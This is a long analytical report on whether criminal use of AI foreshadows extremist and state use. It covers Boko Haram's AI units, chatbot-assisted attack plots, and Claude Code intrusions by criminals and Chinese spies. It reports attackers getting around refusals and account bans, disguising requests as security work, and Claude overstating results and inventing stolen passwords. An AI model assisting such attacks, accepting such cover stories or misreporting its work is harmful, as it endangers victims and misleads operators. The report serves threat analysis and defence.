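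There is also evidence that practice still matters. The hackers in the Mexican case knew something about cybersecurity, and the "dark AI" chatbots that Hughes and colleagues studied seem to have been little help to beginners. Even in the Chinese espionage campaign, people had linked the steps together for the AI. Fraud also involves dealing with people. A fraudster has to notice when a victim becomes suspicious and find someone to move the stolen money, and learns much of this from experience.

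Extremists may already have some of the practice they need to misuse AI. Neves points out that such misuse often takes only skill in manipulation and in getting around technical safeguards, and that extremists have long experience of both from recruiting people and evading moderators. This is a fair point, but it weakens his own argument that cybercriminals are passing AI know-how to extremists, because people who can work out a technique for themselves don't need to learn it from a criminal.

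An analyst can use Kenney's distinction to decide when a person's criminal past matters. If a chatbot can explain a technique well enough for a newcomer to use it, extremists with and without criminal experience will probably adopt it at about the same time. A recruit who has already made a technique work in fraud or hacking is a much better sign that extremists may use it when the technique fails without practice.

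### The Com and 764

The Com is currently the strongest candidate for a network whose members carry AI skills from crime into extremism. Its cybercriminals share online spaces with 764 and similar groups, which blackmail people with sexual images (sextortion). Unlike most of the men Basra and colleagues studied, the Com's hackers have experience of the kinds of crime in which AI is useful.

People in these spaces share instructions. Neves reports that a guide to both card skimming and extortion has circulated in the Com for years. On 4 March 2026, a channel for nihilistic extremists carried a longer compilation on bombs and mass shootings as well as password theft, cryptocurrency and avoiding the police online. In Kenney's terms, such guides contain only techne. They show that criminal and extremist material reaches the same readers, but not that anyone has learned to use it.

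The evidence on AI tools comes closer to showing skill transfer. One Com channel announced a "partnership" with the developer of an unfinished product that was meant to include an AI assistant for finding victims and agents for controlling malicious software. Neves also found a tool for exposing people's private details that its makers promoted in nihilistic extremist channels. An earlier version of the tool's website listed the administrator of a Com channel involved in sextortion as a contact. This suggests that one person took part in both the tool business and the abuse, but it doesn't show which came first.

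That order matters for early warning. A hacker who learned to use AI in fraud and later used it to threaten people would be carrying a criminal skill into extremism. But a member of 764 might equally have started with AI-generated sexual images and taken up fraud afterwards. Neves says some hackers also belong to nihilistic groups, but he names no defendants among them, so readers can't use court files to check how many there are or what each did first. A prosecution would be most useful if investigators had used the defendant's seized devices to date their first fraud, first use of AI and first act of extremist violence.

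The scale of the harm is better documented than AI's part in it. Neves reports at least 5,040 people and organisations harmed in cases linked to the Com over five years, but this figure covers every kind of harm, with or without AI. VOX-Pol compared four types of extremist and found that crude AI-generated memes were widespread in violent nihilistic communities. Making a meme takes no cybercrime experience, so this finding doesn't show that members learned anything from the hackers.

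Whether the Com is a case of transfer to extremists also depends on how the analyst classifies it. Members of 764 who blackmail victims for money or gratification are committing ordinary crimes, however cruel. If she counts only those acts, the network is a case of criminals sharing tools with other criminals. If members also promote mass violence as a cause, she has grounds to treat the same people as extremists, but then, as with a hybrid group, there is almost no lead time.

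She should therefore expect a tool that works for the Com's hackers to quickly reach the members who harass and extort people. She has much less reason to expect it to reach jihadists, whose criminal recruits have mostly been robbers and drug dealers.

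## Comparing criminal and extremist adoption of AI

Former members of Nigeria's Boko Haram say other jihadists began training the group to use AI in about 2023. But in September 2025, David Wells judged that extremists had adopted generative AI much more slowly than organised criminals. Analysts who watch criminals for early warning need to know whether both accounts can be right, because Boko Haram seems to have started early and without any known criminal example.

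### Slow extremists and faster criminals

Wells, who used to lead research at the United Nations counter-terrorism directorate, relied on public evidence such as propaganda, social media posts and police descriptions of a few attacks. Most AI-made Islamic State material came from supporters rather than official accounts. It included translated or repackaged articles from the group's weekly newspaper, *al-Naba*. He found only isolated examples for al-Qaeda. The far right used AI images more widely, to attack immigration in Italy, Germany, France and Ireland, but only about 2% of the British far right's posts on X featured AI content.

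AI has made propaganda easier to produce. ADF (2026), a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, describes an Islamic State programme with AI-generated newsreaders. It quotes a researcher who says one person can now make in hours what used to take a team weeks or months. But Wells saw no great surge in extremist material online, and little evidence that the material reached new kinds of people or had become more persuasive.

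Organised criminals achieved much more with AI than extremists did. They defrauded people and companies with deepfakes (convincing fake video or audio), produced vast amounts of child sexual abuse material, and traded in fake identity documents and "dark" models without safeguards. AI also let people with less technical skill commit some kinds of cybercrime.

Wells compares the two groups to test several explanations for why extremists have been slow to adopt AI. If they lacked money or skill, free and simple chatbots should have solved the problem. If online moderators were blocking AI-made propaganda, they should have been blocking the ordinary kind too. Age and hierarchy might hold back a group like al-Qaeda, but old and hierarchical crime groups have adopted AI. That leaves ideological objections, which criminals seldom have, and the possibility that AI hasn't been worth the effort. Wells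 suggests that extremists may have reached the same conclusion as an MIT study, which found that 95% of generative AI pilot programmes had failed.

Wells makes a good case that criminals had done more harm with AI by 2025, but a weaker one that they adopted it first, because he gives few dates for criminal use. The 2% figure measures how much of the groups' published content involves AI, not how many groups use it. A group that uses AI in only 2 of its 100 posts has still adopted it. Wells also counts the market for "dark" models as evidence of criminal adoption, although Hughes and colleagues found little sign that these products helped beginners.

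### AI units in Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram for her study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published on 10 July 2026. They came from both of the movement's rival factions, the Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and a group known as JAS. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the factions used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek before, during and after attacks. They asked about weapons, explosives, tactics and how to avoid detection, and later used AI to work out what had gone wrong.

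Both factions set up special units of five to 20 people for this work, according to *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*, an article from ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools. They passed questions up to a commander or the unit and got answers back the same way. The units also managed accounts and paid subscriptions on several platforms. When a company refused a request or blocked an account, trained users could often get around the restriction. Because the knowledge belonged to a unit, the faction could keep it even if it lost a member.

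This easily meets the standard of repeated use, but whether it meets the standard of real harm depends on how much AI added, which Juelich didn't measure. Former members credited AI with more powerful bombs and better-coordinated attacks. One said the group had learned that sending 20 fighters instead of 200 sometimes made sense. According to HSToday, the study doesn't claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. But ASIS International quotes a passage saying that several AI-related improvements together enabled complex operations "that would be impossible with any single enhancement alone". Testimony can't establish that, because nobody knows what the same fighters would have managed without AI.

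Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, treats Juelich's work as the first field evidence of a terrorist organisation making advanced AI part of its routine, but notes in *the handler was the app* that Juelich had no server logs or forensic evidence, and no proof that the fighters became more lethal. Former members may exaggerate or repeat what they heard from others, and the 57 interviews were with 27 people, so there are at most 27 witnesses. The interviewees included commanders and technical specialists, who were the most likely to have seen AI in use, so their accounts can't show how common its use was in the movement.

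There are also reasons to believe the former members. They came from rival factions, and members of both described special units and outside trainers, which makes a shared invention less likely. Juelich explains in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that she had worked on the case for almost a decade and still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

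### When the interviews took place

Published accounts disagree about when Juelich did her interviews. The best authority is Juelich herself, who says in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that she did them in summer 2025 and early 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) gives 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025. France 24 says the most recent took place in mid-2025, and Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) gives 2025 and 2026.

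The earlier dates may come from confusing the interviews with the events they describe. ADF reports that the interviewees were last involved with the groups in 2024, and ASIS International says most of the AI use in the study dates from that year.

With the correct dates, the former members were recalling training that had begun two or three years earlier. Some interviewees may also have left later than ADF says. Anyone who left in 2024 could know only secondhand about training that reportedly continued into 2025, and a fighter who used DeepSeek's chatbot in 2024 would have been unusually early, since most of the world first heard of it in January 2025. An analyst would be wise to record the start as "about 2023" and to treat 2024 as the first year of well-supported regular use.

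### How both accounts can be right

Wells and Juelich used different sources. According to France 24, before Juelich's study outsiders mostly inferred how groups like Boko Haram were using AI from traces in online forums and Telegram channels. These groups publish their propaganda, but a commander who asks a chatbot about an ambush has no reason to publish the exchange. In June 2025 a GNET article described terrorist use of AI in Africa as emerging and unsophisticated, although by the former members' account ISWAP's training had already been going on for about two years. Juelich herself told the Washington Examiner that adoption had been faster, more extensive and more systematic than she had thought.

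The two accounts also differ in scope. Wells covered jihadists and the far right in many countries, while Juelich studied only Boko Haram, which is known for adapting quickly and has close ties to Islamic State. Extremists in general could be slow to adopt AI even if Boko Haram was not.

Boko Haram used AI to improve its existing methods, which is evidence against Wells's suggestion that extremists in the regions most affected by terrorism might be content with the methods they had. The group operates in such a region, in a conflict that has killed about 43,000 people. CSIS similarly argues that terrorists often prefer simple methods because they are dependable. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. This is a good reason to doubt that many groups will build complicated AI systems, but a chatbot can also give advice about guns and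 bombs.

Boko Haram's fighters may even have needed such advice more than criminals did, because their mistakes could kill them, while a fraudster whose script fails can call someone else. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner. The AI may not have been as accurate as he believed.

### How late the evidence came

The public learned about Boko Haram's use of AI roughly three years after the training reportedly began. If investigators discover criminal use within months, criminals can appear to have adopted AI about three years before extremists when they were only slightly ahead.

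Juelich's study also came too late to serve as a warning about Boko Haram, regardless of what criminals had done. An analyst who concluded from reading Wells in September 2025 that extremists were still experimenting would have been preparing for adoption that had already happened.

Some people may have known about Boko Haram's use of AI before it was reported publicly. The group used commercial services, and the companies may have missed the activity or noticed it without telling the public. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies, intelligence agencies and independent researchers each hold part of the evidence and have no safe way to combine it. An analyst with access to company records might date the first use quite differently from one who relies on publications.

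### How the knowledge travelled

Boko Haram learned to use AI from other jihadists. Former ISWAP members told Juelich that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State visited repeatedly between 2023 and 2025 to train commanders in person. About 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters attended one session. The trainers supplied laptops, set up accounts and kept helping afterwards. JAS received training through different jihadist contacts. According to HSToday, Juelich thinks AI know-how is moving along the routes that have long carried weapons and drone skills between armed groups.

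Nobody has established how the trainers acquired their skills. They could have learned from criminals, from the public internet or by experimenting, so the interviews show only that jihadists then taught other jihadists.

Extremists also help one another online. Inquirer's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* reports that Yuri Neves and Emily Klein, of the counter-extremism organisation Moonshot, saw extremists on Telegram sharing AI prompts and splitting the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions. Islamic State sympathisers and right-wing extremists were among those who regularly discussed AI in messaging channels.

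This doesn't refute Neves's argument about criminals, since his most specific evidence concerns the Com and the nihilistic groups around it. Cybercriminals may give useful early warning of AI misuse by those groups but be a poor guide to an Islamic State affiliate, which can learn from its parent organisation.

For such an affiliate, training at another affiliate would be a better warning than anything criminals do. Juelich's report, as quoted by ASIS International, says that similar training "has likely reached other affiliates" because Islamic State spreads technical skills across its branches. A forecast for one branch would have to allow for delays in discovery, since activity at Boko Haram went unreported for three years.

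### Attackers who used chatbots

In Europe and North America, the evidence that extremists use AI to plan violence comes mainly from individual attacks and plots. In January 2025, a US special forces soldier set off an explosion in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas after reportedly using ChatGPT to help plan it. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* calls this the first known criminal use of ChatGPT on such a scale in the United States.

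That May, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. Baumgartner (2025) says in *AI at the Centre* that the boy deliberately targeted girls and emailed a manifesto to a newspaper shortly before the attack. According to Wells, he had used AI to draft the manifesto and prepare for the attack. In June, a man arrested for throwing a bomb onto subway tracks in New York said he had "used AI" to help make it.

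Wells argues that AI doesn't appear to have given any of these three people anything they would have struggled to find elsewhere. He also doubts whether at least two of the cases count as terrorism. An analyst could therefore reasonably leave out the Las Vegas case, so its date is an awkward starting point for extremist adoption.

More cases have followed. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026, counts at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025, or about one every two months, although it also refers to an analysis of twelve. In one recent case, Canadian police arrested a Montreal teenager in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack, and allege that he may have used AI to plan it. Research by Broekaert and Webber, cited in Small Wars Journal,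 found a significant increase in such plots during 2025. A wider count by Tech Against Terrorism, cited by Ingram, includes mass violence without a terrorist motive and lists more than 30 cases linked to over 70 deaths, though AI did not necessarily cause those deaths.

A growing number of cases doesn't by itself show that extremists have discovered AI as a weapon. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there were 100 plots in the period ICCT covers, half of them by people who already used chatbots in everyday life. If those people also asked chatbots about their plots out of habit, there would be 50 cases even though nobody had set out to innovate. Wells expected something like this as chatbots became part of everyday life. The count may also have risen because police became more likely to search suspects' chatbot histories. Criminals play no part in either explanation.

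Some violent cases involving chatbots aren't examples of adoption. Ingram describes a lawsuit over a Florida man who died by suicide in October 2025. His father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew the man into a delusion and sent him, armed, to stage a "catastrophic accident" near Miami's airport. Google says Gemini repeatedly identified itself as an AI and referred him to a crisis line. The court hasn't decided the case. If the father is right, the man had no extremist cause and hadn't chosen AI as a tool for violence, so the question of whether he learned from criminals wouldn't apply.

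### One tool, four kinds of extremist

*Artificial Intelligence, Violent Extremism and Nihilistic Violence* (2026), by Stuart Macdonald, Allysa Czerwinsky and colleagues, compares jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists (including "incels", men who resent women for rejecting them) and nihilistic networks. All four used AI to make and edit images and videos, but for markedly different purposes, as Macdonald and Czerwinsky explain in an article for VOX-Pol.

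Jihadists mostly avoided gore, which can trigger moderation systems, and human faces, which their reading of Islam forbids them to depict. They preferred lions, horses and masked fighters, often set to religious chants. The extreme right used lifelike pictures of its ideologues and made jokes of past attackers, showing them dancing or in cute scenes with the number of people they had killed written on top. Some of these pictures got thousands of reactions on platforms such as TikTok, and their banality made them harder for moderators to detect.

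These differences limit how well criminal deepfakes predict extremist ones. A fraudster who imitates a company director needs a convincing face or voice. The extreme right has an obvious use for the same technique, as do nihilistic groups that blackmail people with sexual images. Many jihadists have a doctrinal reason to avoid realistic faces, although Islamic State's AI newsreaders show that some will make exceptions. An analyst who sees a new face-swapping tool on a criminal forum should therefore raise her forecast of extremist use more for the extreme right and nihilistic groups than for jihadists.

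Applying figures from one kind of extremist to all of them would be just as wrong. The 2% share comes from British far-right accounts and isn't evidence about jihadists, and Juelich's interviews don't tell us about those British accounts. In a second article for VOX-Pol, Czerwinsky and Macdonald argue that AI safety work should reflect how different groups use the tools in practice. Forecasts should also take these differences into account.

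### Comparing dates by use

To make the order of adoption clearer, the table lists each use separately, with the earliest reasonably well-dated evidence from the studies and cases above. The true first use may have been much earlier.

| Use of AI | Criminals | Extremists | Did criminals lead? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Little need for it | Islamic State's Khorasan branch, March 2024 | No close criminal equivalent |
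| Translation | No dated case | Islamic State supporters, by September 2025 | Unknown |
| Planning violence | No dated case | Boko Haram, trained from about 2023 and mostly active in 2024 | Not shown |
| Fundraising | No dated case | No dated case | Unknown |
| Fraud | Widespread by 2025 | No dated case | Yes, but the gap is unknown |

The FBI's complaint figures for 2025 suggest that criminals' lead over extremists in adopting AI is clearest in fraud. By contrast, *AI-Age Terrorist Financing* (Blazakis, 2026) still mainly assessed what language models could do for terrorists who wanted to commit fraud or steal money online. However, extremist fraud is easy to mistake for ordinary crime, so extremist use may be undercounted.

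Criminals' lead in fraud also doesn't mean that they were ahead of extremists in using AI overall. On the dark-web forum Dread, the first mentions of AI in the communities for carrying out fraud and for extracting the money date from about May 2024 and February 2025 respectively. ISWAP's commanders had reportedly begun their training by then. Dread is only one forum, and fraudsters elsewhere probably started sooner, but which group seems to be ahead depends heavily on which criminals and which use of AI the analyst picks.

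There is less evidence on fundraising. Blazakis argues that language models could help terrorists write persuasive appeals faster and tailor them to donors' cultures. That is plausible, since AI already produces other propaganda, but it doesn't show whether or when terrorists began using AI this way. Translation is also hard to date, because it is such an ordinary use of AI that few people would think to report it. Fraudsters and propagandists could each have started translating with AI on the day they first opened a chatbot.

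Criminal use of AI is a less reliable warning of extremist propaganda and planning. Extremists had their own reasons to make AI newsreaders and didn't need a criminal scheme to come first. The known evidence suggests that extremists used AI to help plan violence before criminals did, but this may only be because a researcher interviewed extremists. Robbers, kidnappers and drug cartels also plan violence, and some may have asked chatbots for help in 2023 without anyone finding out.

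Criminal use of AI for fraud has so far not been followed by documented extremist use, so an analyst who predicted in early 2025 that extremists would take it up within twelve months would have had no well-documented case to support her. Extremists have also used AI to plan violence without any known earlier criminal use, so waiting for criminals to do it first would have given no warning about Boko Haram. Both kinds of case lower the test's likelihood ratio.

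Interviews could fill part of the gap. Kidnapping gangs in north-western Nigeria were apparently broadcasting on TikTok before members of Boko Haram were. Researchers could ask former gang members when they first used a chatbot and for what, as Juelich asked former jihadists, to find out whether criminals in the same country had planned violence with AI before 2023.

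## Comparing criminal and state adoption of AI

Governments employ trained hackers and have large budgets, so they have less reason than extremists to wait until criminals have shown that a tool works. But some governments hire criminals, and at least one steals money itself, so state and criminal activity are hard to separate. AI companies' threat reports now describe enough cases to compare the dates of criminal and state use, at least for hacking and for influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion.

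A company may publish a case months after finding it, so the table lists the dates of activity and disclosure separately. "By" before a date means the activity may have begun earlier.

| Use of AI | Criminal activity | Disclosed | State activity | Disclosed | Who was first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with research and phishing | Undated | – | By February 2024 | February 2024 | Unknown |
| Malware that queries a model while running | No dated case | – | June 2025 | July 2025 | States, on thin evidence |
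| Intrusion with AI advice at most stages | By June 2025 | August 2025 | By November 2024 | August 2025 | Probably states |
| Intrusion with an agent acting inside victims' networks | By June 2025 | August 2025 | By mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Apparently criminals, by about three months |
| Intrusion with an agent doing most of the work | Between December 2025 and August 2026 | September 2026 | By mid-September 2025 | November 2025 | Apparently states, by 11 to 50 weeks |
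| Exploit for an unknown flaw, developed with AI | By May 2026 | May 2026 | No clear case | – | Unknown |
| Ransomware run by a model | By July 2026 | 2026 | No known case | – | Criminals |
| Influence operations | No close equivalent | – | By May 2024 | May 2024 | States |

The three rows on intrusions apply different standards to the same small set of cases, so adding up the last column would count some cases more than once.

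### Research, malware and exploits

In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea were using language models for tasks such as research, translation and drafting phishing messages. Criminals had been discussing AI on the dark-web forum Dread since before ChatGPT existed, but we can't tell from those discussions when they first used it. Which group started first probably matters little, because both may have started when chatbots became popular. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), attackers mostly use models as everyone else does, to look things up and fix problems.

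The evidence on malware that queries a model while running is thinner than the table may suggest. Google reported in November 2025 that Russian military hackers had used such malware against Ukraine in June. Ukraine's computer emergency team had already disclosed it in July. Google Threat Intelligence Group has since described PROMPTSPY, Android malware that asks Google's Gemini model how to operate the victim's device. The group doesn't say whether criminals or spies made it. If criminals turned out to have made an earlier program of this kind, the order would reverse.

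On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group disclosed that criminals had an exploit, apparently developed with AI, for a previously unknown software flaw. It is the first known exploit of this kind. Several prominent criminals had planned to use it in a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the flaw and alerting the software's maker. The case therefore counts as a trial with no known harm, but it is still evidence against the view of Hughes and colleagues that underground criminals lack the skill for frontier techniques.

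It is much weaker evidence that criminals did this before states, because it shows only that criminals were caught first. Google gave no date for the work and inferred the use of AI from the code, which contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. A government hacker who tidied up the code would have removed those clues. The same report describes Chinese and North Korean groups pursuing similar work. One of the North Korean groups, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check exploits for them.

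Criminals' lead over states is clearest in ransomware. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a British-based seller who had offered AI-written ransomware since at least January 2025, for $400 to $1,200, and who seemed unable to build it without Claude's help. By July 2026, a model had run an entire ransomware operation, the first documented case. No state is known to have done the same, though NotPetya shows that a state can disguise an attack as ransomware. An analyst could reasonably predict that a particular state will follow by a particular date, then check whether it does.

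### Influence operations

Criminal use of AI gives little warning of AI-assisted influence operations, because criminals seldom make money by changing people's politics. OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 that groups in Russia, China and Iran were using its models for such operations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine more, run by governments, state media, private firms, domestic political operators and an opposition movement in exile.

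In these cases, the actor most like a criminal is a firm that sells influence to anyone who pays. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, changing their political slant to suit the customer. Anthropic found signs that some customers had a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but no evidence that a government directed the work. Analysts who want early warning of state propaganda would learn more from watching firms like this than from watching fraudsters, because a government can hire such a firm without building its own operation.

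Even then, she would be predicting attempts more than effects. Most of the content in the nine operations drew little or no real audience. It spread most widely where state media distributed it, as in the Central African Republic, where a Russian operative used Claude to write material for a local radio station. Fraudsters' use of AI can't give early warning of that kind of reach.

Voice cloning may be an exception. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload had apparently cloned the voices of real journalists. Fraudsters also need convincing voices, so their success with a new cloning tool would at least show that it fools people. But nobody can say how much warning that would give without knowing when fraudsters and influence campaigns each used the same tool.

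### The 2025 agent cases as a worked example

Two cases from 2025 come closest to a fair comparison, because both involved Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming. In one, a criminal used it to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threatened to publish the data unless they paid, sometimes asking for more than $500,000. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group used it to try to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded with a handful.

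Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company identified the criminal activity in June 2025 and detected the espionage in mid-September. MITRE also dates the Chinese campaign to September. The catalogue Malpedia lists 27 August and 13 November as the publication dates of the two reports. If mid-September means the 15th, and June means any day from the 1st to the 30th, the sums are:

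lead time = 77 to 106 days

delay before outsiders could read about the criminal case = 58 to 87 days

usable warning = 19 days − time needed to respond

The uncertainty about whether the criminal started in June does not affect the last line. A later start would shorten the lead and the delay equally, so the last line depends only on when outsiders could read about the criminal and when the state group began. The June date is uncertain because, according to Anthropic's August report, the criminal hit the 17 organisations "in just the last month". That is hard to reconcile with a June start unless the company wrote the passage long before publishing it.

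Nineteen days is also the longest the warning could have been. It assumes that the Chinese group started on the day Anthropic noticed it, but the group had first built software for directing several copies of Claude at once. If that work and the first intrusions began before 27 August, the public warning came too late even for a defender who could respond instantly. A company that needed a month to change its defences would have been at least 11 days late in any case.

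The two reports were published 78 days apart, but the state campaign had already been detected for the last 59 of those days. Comparing publication dates would therefore greatly overstate the time available to prepare.

Anthropic had more time than outsiders. It knew about the criminal in June, at least 77 days before it detected the spies, and began developing a new detection tool in response. It is unclear whether that tool helped catch the Chinese group, since Anthropic says only that the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection. But if criminal cases warn of state cases, the companies that see them first can benefit most. Sharing findings privately before publication would give other defenders some of the same advantage.

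### Whether the spies learned from the criminal

Anthropic calls the Chinese campaign an escalation from the criminal case, but it gives no evidence that the spies knew about the criminal. They were detected at most 19 days after the first report was published, which left little time to read about the idea, build software around it and attack 30 organisations. They could have heard about the criminal privately. The criminal and the spies both disguised their requests as legitimate security work, but that cover story is so obvious that they could easily have thought of it separately.

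The release of Claude Code, as a common cause of both cases, explains the timing better. Anthropic previewed the tool in February 2025 and made it generally available in May. The company found the criminal about a month after the general release and the spies within four months. Both had a reason to try a tool that could carry out long technical tasks, and a state group that wanted to control several copies at once may well have needed longer to start. Anthropic could test this explanation by checking the two sets of accounts for shared instructions or files. Without such evidence, an analyst in 2025 would have done better to watch for capable new AI agents than for criminals using them.

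She also had a more direct sign of state interest. The August report that described the criminal also described a Chinese operation against Vietnamese telecommunications companies, government databases and agricultural systems. The operation had lasted nine months, so it began no later than November 2024. The attackers used Claude for advice and programming in 12 of the 14 types of activity in MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods. Anyone who read the whole report would have known that Chinese hackers were already using the same company's models, and would have had less to learn from the criminal's case.

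Whether criminals or states adopted AI first therefore depends on how much the AI has to do for a case to count. Chinese hackers were probably the first to use Claude as an adviser at most stages of an attack. The criminal was apparently the first to let an AI agent act inside victims' networks. Chinese spies were then the first known to have an agent do most of the work.

### From states to everyone else

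The last of those methods, used by the Chinese group, has since spread to every class of attacker that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, according to its September 2026 report. A business worried about criminals could therefore have treated the state case as a warning. It had between 18 and 291 days from the publication of that case to the first criminal equivalent, including any time it needed to respond. The range is wide because the report gives few dates for individual cases.

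AI use may have "spread" to criminals without their learning it from spies. Anthropic says the cases were unconnected, and that free software now reproduces much of what the Chinese group had built for itself. Criminals could therefore download a substitute, whereas with EternalBlue they reused a state's own code. Better models would also have made that software work better for everyone.

Anthropic also finds that AI has largely removed the advantage in staff and tools that government hackers had over people working alone. Three cases from the report show what this means:

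- A Russian espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its agents rebuilt its malware automatically whenever security software detected it.
- A suspected affiliate of the criminal collective ShinyHunters broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. AI agents did nearly all the work.
- One French-speaking activist got inside at least 14 of 42 targets, which included European political parties and media. This person fits none of the three groups, having a political aim but no known link to violence or a government.

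These cases are good evidence that a few people can now run attacks that once needed a team, but weaker evidence about the gap between criminals and the best state hackers. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, so it is comparing some of the most capable criminals with the state hackers who were caught. Governments may do their most sensitive work on models that no American company can monitor. People still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and in several of the most serious break-ins they directed every step. States may keep a large advantage in knowing whom to attack and what to do with the information they steal.

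Still, the gap in technical skill between criminals and states has probably narrowed, because AI models now supply much of the skill. On 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a blog post about two AI models that had solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* quotes the NCSC as calling this "a significant step up in cyber capability".

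### What a narrower gap does to warning

When criminals and states can use a new model equally well, the time between their first uses should shrink. The delay in discovering and publishing a case won't automatically shrink with it, so the usable warning falls by a larger proportion than the lead time. In the 2025 example, most of the lead time had passed before the report was published. If the lead had been 40 days and everything else had stayed the same, the report would have come out after the spies had started.

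Defenders also have less time once an attack begins. One ShinyHunters affiliate went from a single stolen login token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. After the December test, the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies. A few extra weeks of warning may add little, whether or not an organisation can do this.

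A narrower gap also makes criminal use a less informative signal. Anthropic advises readers to assume that any motivated attacker can now do what its report describes. Suppose an analyst accepts this and estimates an 80% chance that a hostile state will use a given technique within a year. If she then sees criminals using it, and the likelihood ratio is 4, her forecast rises to 94%. Had she started at 10%, the same signal would have raised her forecast to 31%. The rise from 10% to 31% might change a decision, but anyone who would act at 94% would probably have acted at 80% already.

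Criminal cases can still show how a technique works in practice. The Chinese group found that Claude sometimes overstated its results or made up passwords it claimed to have stolen, so people had to check its work. If criminals using a newer model no longer had that problem, that would be a reason to expect more automated state attacks too, because the model would have improved and the criminals would merely be the first people seen benefiting.

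### When the criminal is already the state

Anthropic also warns that an operation's sophistication no longer reveals who is behind it. Attribution was difficult even before AI, because governments hire criminals, tolerate them and pretend to be them.

Russia has directed criminal hackers, tolerated them and imitated them. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of its security service, the FSB, with directing criminal hackers who broke into Yahoo. One of the hackers had also used his access for personal profit, so the same intrusion served both espionage and theft. Russian authorities have long tolerated many ransomware gangs, provided they avoid victims in Russia. The Russian military also disguised NotPetya, a destructive attack, as extortion.

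In Iran, the same people can work for the state and commit crimes of their own. The FBI and other American agencies said in August 2024 that a group of Iranian hackers was helping ransomware gangs break into organisations in return for a share of the ransom. The group was also stealing information for the Iranian government, which had probably not approved the ransomware work. The hackers didn't tell the gangs where they were based, so the gangs may not have known that they were dealing with people who worked for a state.

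North Korea's example involves AI, unlike those of the other two countries. Anthropic's August 2025 report describes North Koreans who used Claude to get remote programming jobs under false identities and do the work. They seemed unable to write basic code or send a professional email without it. About 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. The FBI estimates that such schemes earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year for the country's weapons programmes. This is state misuse because the workers act for a government that is evading sanctions, although to an employer it looks like ordinary employment fraud.

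North Korea's hackers also extort money directly. American prosecutors said in 2024 that members of the group now known as APT45 had attacked US hospitals with ransomware and spent some of the proceeds on espionage. If Google had seen only the group's ransomware activity, it might have classified those thousands of prompts as criminal.

AI companies can struggle to classify such people even with access to their accounts. Anthropic tracked a Chinese-speaking espionage operation that scanned foreign governments' networks and gathered material matching state intelligence priorities. At least two of its members were undergraduates, and one was applying for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. Their hands-on break-ins were all against victims inside China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. They might have been contractors, students building a reputation, or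 both. One of their automated programmes found more than a dozen possible, previously unknown flaws in a month, so who they were working for affects whether a state belongs in that row of the table.

Stolen accounts also make it harder to tell who is using AI. Several attackers in the September 2026 report ran their operations using AI access stolen from legitimate customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. Criminals now trade in such access, and a government could buy it as easily as a fraudster could.

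If an analyst filed the North Korean job fraud under crime until the FBI traced the money, criminals would wrongly appear to have adopted AI before states. To avoid this, the analyst should keep a separate "unknown" category and revise each case's date when its attribution changes.

A state attack misclassified as criminal may still be valuable as evidence of what that state is doing now. The choice of victim can help identify such cases. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* takes its title from an estimate by the NCSC chief in June 2026. The figure isn't specific to ransomware, where criminals probably account for a larger share. But if a supposed gang attacks a power company and shows little interest in being paid, an analyst should immediately consider whether a state is responsible, rather than treat the attack as a sign of what states might do later.

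### The British forecast to 2028

In its annual review, published on 3 November 2026, the NCSC says it is "highly likely" that someone will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028 (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). It also thinks it highly likely that China, Russia and other states will "routinely use AI cyber" for geopolitical ends by then (Constantin, 2026, *NCSC annual review*). In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80% to 90%.

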